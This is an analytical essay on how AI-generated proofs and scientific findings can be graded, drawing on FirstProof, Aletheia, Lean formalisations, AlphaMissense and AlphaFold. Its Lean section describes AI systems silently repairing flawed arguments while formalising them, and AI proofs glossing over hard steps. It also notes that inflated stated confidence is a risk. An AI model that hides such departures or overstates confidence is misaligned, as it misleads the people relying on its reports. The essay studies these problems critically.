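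How many of the six count as correct depends on who judged them. The organizers didn't grade the first round, and its results rested on "informal community consensus", according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Five seem to have met that standard, since Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct.

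A blind panel was harder to satisfy. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, had at least three mathematicians judge each of OpenAI's ten released proofs without knowing which system had written it. The experts unanimously accepted three proofs and unanimously rejected three. The other four were inconclusive because the experts did not all reach the same firm verdict. So at most three of the six proofs that OpenAI first named won every expert's approval. The panel's organizers had built a competing system, which received eight unanimous approvals under the same procedure, but the blinding offers some protection against favouritism.

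The two counts may be compatible, because unanimous approval is hard to get. If all five proofs are correct and each expert independently accepts a correct proof 85% of the time, all three experts will accept a given proof 61% of the time. About three of the five proofs would then be expected to get unanimous approval.

Even if five of the six did hold, that would be very weak evidence about calibration. Under the usual assumption that the six are independent, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from 36% to 99.6%. With three of six, it runs from 12% to 88%. OpenAI also gave no number for "a high chance", so almost any result could be consistent with the claim. If OpenAI had said "90%" and 90 of 100 proofs had held, the interval would have been 82–95%, narrow enough to call the claim well calibrated.

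The sample is somewhat more informative about discrimination. If the five proofs that appeared correct are the five OpenAI kept on its list, then all five were among the six it first named. Someone who picked six of the ten proofs at random would include all five only 2.4% of the time. This is decent evidence that OpenAI and its advisers could tell the better proofs from the worse ones, although people who judged the proofs informally may have known which ones the company favoured.

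Experts can agree about a proof and still grade it differently, as happened with Google DeepMind's attempt at the ten FirstProof problems. Its agent, Aletheia, offered solutions to six. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the experts they consulted unanimously accepted five of these. Five of seven experts accepted the remaining solution, to problem 8. All seven essentially agreed about the mathematics and none found an error, but they disagreed about whether a sketchy step was compatible with "publishable after minor revisions", the company's definition of "correct".

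DeepMind almost missed this disagreement because the first three outside specialists all accepted the solution. The company consulted more people only because an internal mathematician had doubts. The blind panel run by Zhao and colleagues reached the same totals for Aletheia, with five unanimous approvals and one inconclusive verdict. An endorsing body could avoid some of this disagreement by grading correctness and completeness separately.

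DeepMind also had a model grade Aletheia's proofs. It ran the agent on two base models and had Gemini 3 Deep Think label each proof "correct", "fixable" or "wrong". Of the 12 proofs the company later evaluated, the model had labelled ten "correct", which its instructions defined as flawless and needing no changes. Experts accepted eight of those ten, counting the divided verdict on problem 8 as an acceptance. They found one inadequate, and another was based on a misreading of the question. The system revised the two "fixable" proofs, and one turned out to be right. Two proofs are too few to show whether those labelled "correct" are right more often than those labelled "fixable", but two failures in ten is a high rate for proofs labelled flawless.

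The organizers have since made the grading stricter. For the second round, in June 2026, about 30 referees judged 39 anonymous solutions, at least two referees per solution, on a four-step scale from "essentially flawless" to rejection. Some referees still had to ask the editors where the boundaries between categories were. Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports, so others can examine how well the referees agreed. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that AI solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, which could mislead a referee who reads only parts of a proof.

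According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong proofs could earn negative marks in the third round, whose results came out on 14 October, while blanks and admitted partial results scored zero on correctness. Submitting a proof was therefore a crude statement of confidence. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system maximizes its expected score by submitting only proofs that it estimates are more likely right than wrong.

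*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Because Siege declined five problems, the referees had five fewer proofs to check, but only 60% of the proofs it submitted were correct. A system that withholds doubtful answers can therefore still be less reliable than one that answers nearly everything.

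## What a grade can rest on when the body cannot check the finding

The FirstProof referees could read every solution they judged. An endorsing body often can't, because a proof is too long, there are too few experts, or the AI system's work is beyond what any of them understand. The body could instead base a grade on the system's record on findings that people have checked, full checks of a few findings drawn at random, a machine-checked proof, or the system's stated confidence.

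### A record on checked cases

Clinical geneticists already turn AI output into graded evidence. A *missense variant* is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Most are harmless but some cause disease, and laboratories rarely have experimental results for every variant a patient carries. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense therefore score variants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for variants more likely to cause disease.

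American guidelines for classifying genetic variants let laboratories combine evidence of four strengths. In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines as a Bayesian classification framework* (2018), Sean Tavtigian and colleagues gave each strength a number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the variant is harmful. They set "very strong" at 350, and each lower level is the square root of the one above it.

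| Strength of evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Chance of harm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

A 10% chance that a variant is pathogenic means odds of 1 to 9. Strong evidence multiplies those odds by 18.7, which raises the chance to 18.7 / 27.7, or about 68%. Laboratories call a variant "likely pathogenic" only when the chance is at least 90%, so a strong score from a predictor isn't enough on its own for that label.

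The multipliers come from counting, and a body could count AI-written proofs in the same way. Suppose it collects 100 sound proofs and 100 faulty ones, and a scoring program gives its top score to 56 of the sound proofs and 3 of the faulty ones. The top score is about 18.7 times as common among sound proofs as among faulty ones, which makes it strong evidence that a proof is sound. If 100 of the next 1,000 proofs are sound, the program will give its top score to about 56 sound proofs and 27 faulty ones, so about two thirds of the top-scoring proofs will be sound. If half of the new proofs are sound, that share rises to 95%, and if 1% are, it falls to 16%. The body therefore has to know roughly how common sound proofs are before it can turn a score into a probability.

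Vikas Pejaver and colleagues faced this problem in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (2022). They estimated that only 4.41% of the variants in question were harmful, so they required larger multipliers, from 2.41 for supporting evidence to 1,124 for very strong evidence. They then took variants that experts had classified, removed any used to train the tools, and measured how often variants with similar scores were harmful. Of the 13 tools they tested, BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4 could give strong evidence that a variant was harmful, and REVEL could also give very strong evidence that a few variants were harmless.

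Timothy Bergquist and colleagues applied the method to newer tools in *Calibration of additional computational tools* (2025). AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY all reached "strong" for harmful variants and "moderate" for harmless ones, though sometimes for few variants. DeepMind, which developed AlphaMissense, labels a variant "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564. Bergquist's independent team counted a score as even supporting evidence only from 0.792, and as strong evidence only from 0.990, so a variant scoring 0.7 gets DeepMind's label even though the team would not count that score as evidence of harm.

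Pejaver's team also advised laboratories to choose one tool in advance, because consulting several and reporting the most favourable score overstates the evidence. Multiplying the scores of two tools doesn't work either, since the tools are often trained on the same data.

The weak point of such a record is the source of its checked cases. Experts have classified more variants in well-studied genes than in other genes, and they sometimes used older predictors to classify them. A new tool can therefore score well partly because it resembles those predictors.

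### Full checks of a random sample

A body that can't check every finding may be able to check some of them completely. If it picks those at random, it can use the results to infer something about the rest.

Suppose a share *p* of a large collection of findings is correct. The chance that *n* findings drawn at random all hold is *p*ⁿ. To support a success rate above *p* at the 95% level, the body needs a run of successes that would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were only *p*:

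*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

For *p* = 0.9 this gives 28.4, so the body must check 29 findings. The table uses the IPCC's thresholds for "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain".

| Success rate to support | Checks needed if all hold | Checks needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 66% | 8 | 12 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The body must fix the number of checks beforehand. If it stops whenever the results look good, the 5% no longer applies.

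Checking the 299 proofs in the last row would take about 230 referees at the rate of FirstProof's second round, which needed about 30 referees for 39 solutions. A finite collection needs somewhat fewer checks because the sample covers more of it. For 722 manuscripts, 225 clean checks would support a success rate above 99%.

OpenAI's October release contains families of manuscripts, and one mistake can invalidate several manuscripts in a family. Random sampling also keeps this dependence from biasing an estimate for the collection, since every manuscript has the same chance of selection. The dependence still matters if the body wants to predict how the model will do on new problems.

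The body has to check every proof it draws. If the referees replace a proof nobody can follow with an easier one, they are no longer sampling the whole collection. If they draw 29 proofs, find 26 correct and give up on three, and the body counts those three as failures, the sample supports only a success rate above about 75%, not 90%.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew did not come from a random sample, which is why they give only a minimum number of errors. The number withdrawn depends on two unknowns:

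withdrawn = 722 × share with a serious error × share of those errors found.

Three withdrawals would mean an error rate of 0.4% if readers had found every serious error, about 4% if they had found a tenth of them, and about 21% if they had found one in 50. The withdrawals are equally consistent with all three rates, because errors in manuscripts that nobody has read are not counted.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI will publish more formalisations as they become available, but these don't solve this. The easiest proofs to formalise will probably come first, and readers may not learn of failed attempts. OpenAI could fix both problems by letting an outsider draw 29 manuscripts at random and reporting what happened to each.

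### Machine-checked proof

If a body has a formal proof, it doesn't need to know how reliable the author is. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or assume something extra as an axiom, but a reviewer can have Lean list both. If the list contains only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from them, even if nobody understands the proof.

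This guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bug. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its AI system Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians said that several Lean proof-checkers had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The article concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs.

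That leaves out whether the Lean text expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Checking this should take little work, because the hypothesis is short and uses standard definitions. It took much more work for Yang–Mills theory, where the physicists found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was too weak.

Lean also doesn't check the written paper. In September 2026 OpenAI published a write-up of its Navier–Stokes proof together with a Lean formalisation, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper "on the human side", according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*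 (2026). One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans".

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe two places where the paper and the Lean code differ. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns an operation that turns one smooth function into another. The lemma bounds the size of the new function's first *m* derivatives, using a bound on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the original. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it assumes more than the paper does and doesn't establish the paper's version.

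Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that a solution is unique. The Lean version contains an extra quantity and reaches its bound by a different method. They claim only that Lean hasn't confirmed the paper in these two places, not that the paper is wrong.

A much simpler example in their study shows how this can happen. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That factorization is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw the faulty proof next to the accepted Lean version could easily have believed the faulty proof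 was correct.

An AI system that formalises a proof usually revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a gap, the system can succeed only by departing from that argument, so it may repair the error without reporting it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this problem, because someone would have to check the translation too.

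They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. Their argument is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a specialist comparing two particular lemmas. They did this themselves, though they found it very time-consuming.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That is plausible, but it supports the critics' main point, because Lean would then have checked only one of the two. Kevin Buzzard said at the Royal Society in late October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

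A formal proof of a paper's theorem is still some evidence that the paper's own argument is sound. Suppose that before any formalisation the body sees a 60% chance that the written argument is sound, a 20% chance that the theorem is true but the argument unsound, and a 20% chance that the theorem is false. A Lean proof rules out the last case. If a formal proof was equally likely in the other two, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 60/80, or 75%. More Lean checks of the same theorem can't raise it further. To do that, the body would have to compare the paper with the code, perhaps starting with randomly chosen lemmas.

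### The AI system's own confidence

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a system's own confidence can be useful. For each *residue*, or amino acid in the chain, it gives a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how well the structure around that residue would match one found by experiment. DeepMind describes scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low.

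In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold's confidence scores with experimental structures and found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and measured accuracy. The score varies along the chain, so a biologist can rely on a protein's well-predicted core and ignore a doubtful tail, a distinction that a single grade for the whole protein would hide.

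AlphaFold's confidence score works well because DeepMind trained it against structures that experimenters had already determined, which makes it a kind of track record on checked cases. But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2024), they found substantial errors in about 10% of the predictions with the highest confidence.

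General-purpose models have done much worse when asked to state their confidence. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 161 questions about images biologists use at work, such as gel blots and plots of cell counts. In one experiment, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct" and 5 meant that little meaningful uncertainty remained.

Even the best model was right on only about 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5. Among the seven models with enough low ratings for a comparison, highly rated answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Two other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, gave a high rating to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings were of little use for telling good answers from bad.

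In the confidence experiment, the models could only look at the picture. When Lau and colleagues let them crop, enlarge and measure it with code, the best accuracy rose from 26.5% to about 66%, so the confidence experiment doesn't show that AI systems can't read such images. The published confidence results don't cover the setup with code, and a model that can measure an image may also judge its own answers better.

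A body could recalibrate these ratings, as with the intelligence analysts' forecasts, and report a 30% chance wherever the model writes "likely correct". But the rating may still carry little information. Suppose a model rates half of its answers highly and gets 30% of those right, against 15% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 22.5%, so a high rating raises the odds that an answer is right from 0.29 to 0.43. That is a factor of about 1.5, which is too small to count as supporting evidence, the weakest level on Tavtigian's scale.

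Basing grades on a model's stated confidence also gives developers a reason to raise it. AlphaFold's users can compare its scores with published structures, so they would easily notice inflated scores. People relying on a proof that no one has checked have no such comparison, and a developer could train its model to sound sure. A body should therefore use stated confidence only for a model version it has tested itself, and test again when the developer changes the model.

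### When the new finding is unlike the checked ones

A record helps only if the new finding resembles the cases behind it. Those cases form the *reference class*, and a body can usually choose among several. Suppose a model has been right on 95% of its checked proofs in number theory and 70% of its checked proofs longer than 100 pages. For a number theory proof longer than 100 pages, a body could defend either figure. Perhaps only three earlier proofs belong to both groups, which is too few for a reliable rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but people can disagree about when statistics become reliable. A body should therefore choose its classes before it sees the finding, because otherwise it may pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

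AlphaFold's developers, for example, warn users that they did not validate the system for predicting the effects of mutations and don't expect it to capture single changes that make a protein unstable. A biologist who trusts a high score for such a mutant is relying on its record on other proteins.

The problem gets worse as AI systems surpass the people who check them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 proofs, and experts can follow 800 of them and find 95% of those correct. If only 60% of the other 200 are correct, the overall rate is 88%, but the experts see only the 95%. Their record leaves out the proofs that most need a grade. The experts may also approve subtle errors. If 10 of 100 proofs are wrong and they catch only five, the record will show 95% correct when the true rate is 90%.

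If other AI systems check a finding, their reliability is also in question. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, suggests testing them as a laboratory tests an instrument, with one case known to be correct and others that each contain a planted error. In a pilot on organic chemistry, she gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct set of laboratory results and five altered ones. It found three of the errors when asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what.

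In one of these two cases, ChatGPT recognized an error in the scale of the experiment but drew the wrong conclusion from the corrected figures. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results, though its calculation there was right. A body that tested a checker only on faulty cases would miss such false alarms. Five errors are far too few to measure a detection rate, since the 95% interval for detecting three of five is 15% to 95%. Lavinda presents the pilot as a demonstration of the method and calls for repeated tests.

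Planted errors can also show whether several AI checkers fail together. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they err independently, both will miss about 2 of the same 200 planted errors. If both miss the same 16, the second checker has reduced the rate of missed errors only from 10% to 8%, and the body shouldn't count it as a full second opinion. But people can plant only errors they understand, so a checker that passes this test may still miss the kind of mistake that only a more capable system would make.

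Some findings avoid this difficulty because they are much easier to check than to produce, though a drug's effect on deaths is not one of them. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Theorems with formal proofs have the same advantage, since a proof checker's kernel can verify a proof without being able to discover it.

A body can also build a better reference class over time by recording a probability for each unread proof now and scoring that probability when someone formalises or refutes the proof. These proofs would be closer to the ones it has to grade, because nobody could check them at the time. The record would take years to build and would still exclude proofs that stay unresolved. For now, a wide range of probabilities is more honest than carrying 95% over from easier proofs.

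### Rankings of verification

Two proposals from 2026 rank or sort the ways to check AI-produced research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks them in eight tiers by the strength of the signal each gives. Formal verifiers such as Lean are in the top tier, with executable tests and physical experiments just below. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and a model's opinion.

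Their examples support placing model opinion in a low tier. The developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when grading them. The examples also show that a high tier doesn't guarantee a sound finding. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether it had identified the products correctly.

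Ding and colleagues also recorded what developers disclosed about 24 AI research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported check that the results were new. The novelty figure is less certain because raters who classified the systems independently agreed less often about it. Lean can't replace a novelty check, since it verifies a proof whether or not the theorem is new.

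*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) pairs each kind of evidence with a claim it supports and a stronger claim it doesn't, rather than ranking the kinds in one order. The table shortens three of the paper's examples.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Stronger claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a specialized model such as AlphaFold | The model supports this candidate structure | An experiment has proved its function |
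| A proof checker or program test | The result meets the stated formal conditions | It explains a mechanism or holds in the physical world |
| A robotic laboratory's measurements | The robot made the target under these conditions | The material is new or ready for use |

Li's approach suits a graded statement better than Ding's ranking, because the best check depends on the claim. Lean gives better evidence than a human referee that a formal theorem is true. But if the claim is that the written Navier–Stokes argument is correct, a careful human reading is better evidence than Lean's acceptance of a different argument, even though Ding ranks human judgement far below formal proof. The ranking can still help a body choose between checks of the same claim. Li's proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that two panels would agree on which claims a piece of evidence supports.

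### What could support the two invented grades

Lean's acceptance of the unread proof can support a very high grade for the formal statement, even if the AI system surpasses every living mathematician. To grade the manuscript's argument, the body needs other evidence, such as a random sample of the system's earlier manuscripts that people have compared with their Lean versions. Until it has such evidence, it should mark the argument "not assessed" so that readers don't assume Lean's result covers it.

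If the panel chose the drug's three clean trials at random, they support only the claim that the AI system copies more than 37% of trials correctly, because a system with 37% accuracy would copy all three correctly about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The system's record on other reviews could be much stronger evidence. But even if 29 randomly chosen trials from similar reviews were all clean, the error rate could still be as high as 10% per trial, and nine trials with independent errors at that rate would all be clean only 39% of the time.

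If 299 trials have been rechecked and no errors found, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 1% per trial. The chance of an error somewhere in the nine is then at most 9%, even if errors come in clusters. That would be a good basis for a grade, provided the earlier reviews used the same version of the system and similar trial reports. But rechecking 299 trials takes far more work than rechecking nine, so a single panel should recheck the nine, and building the larger record makes sense only if many panels share it.
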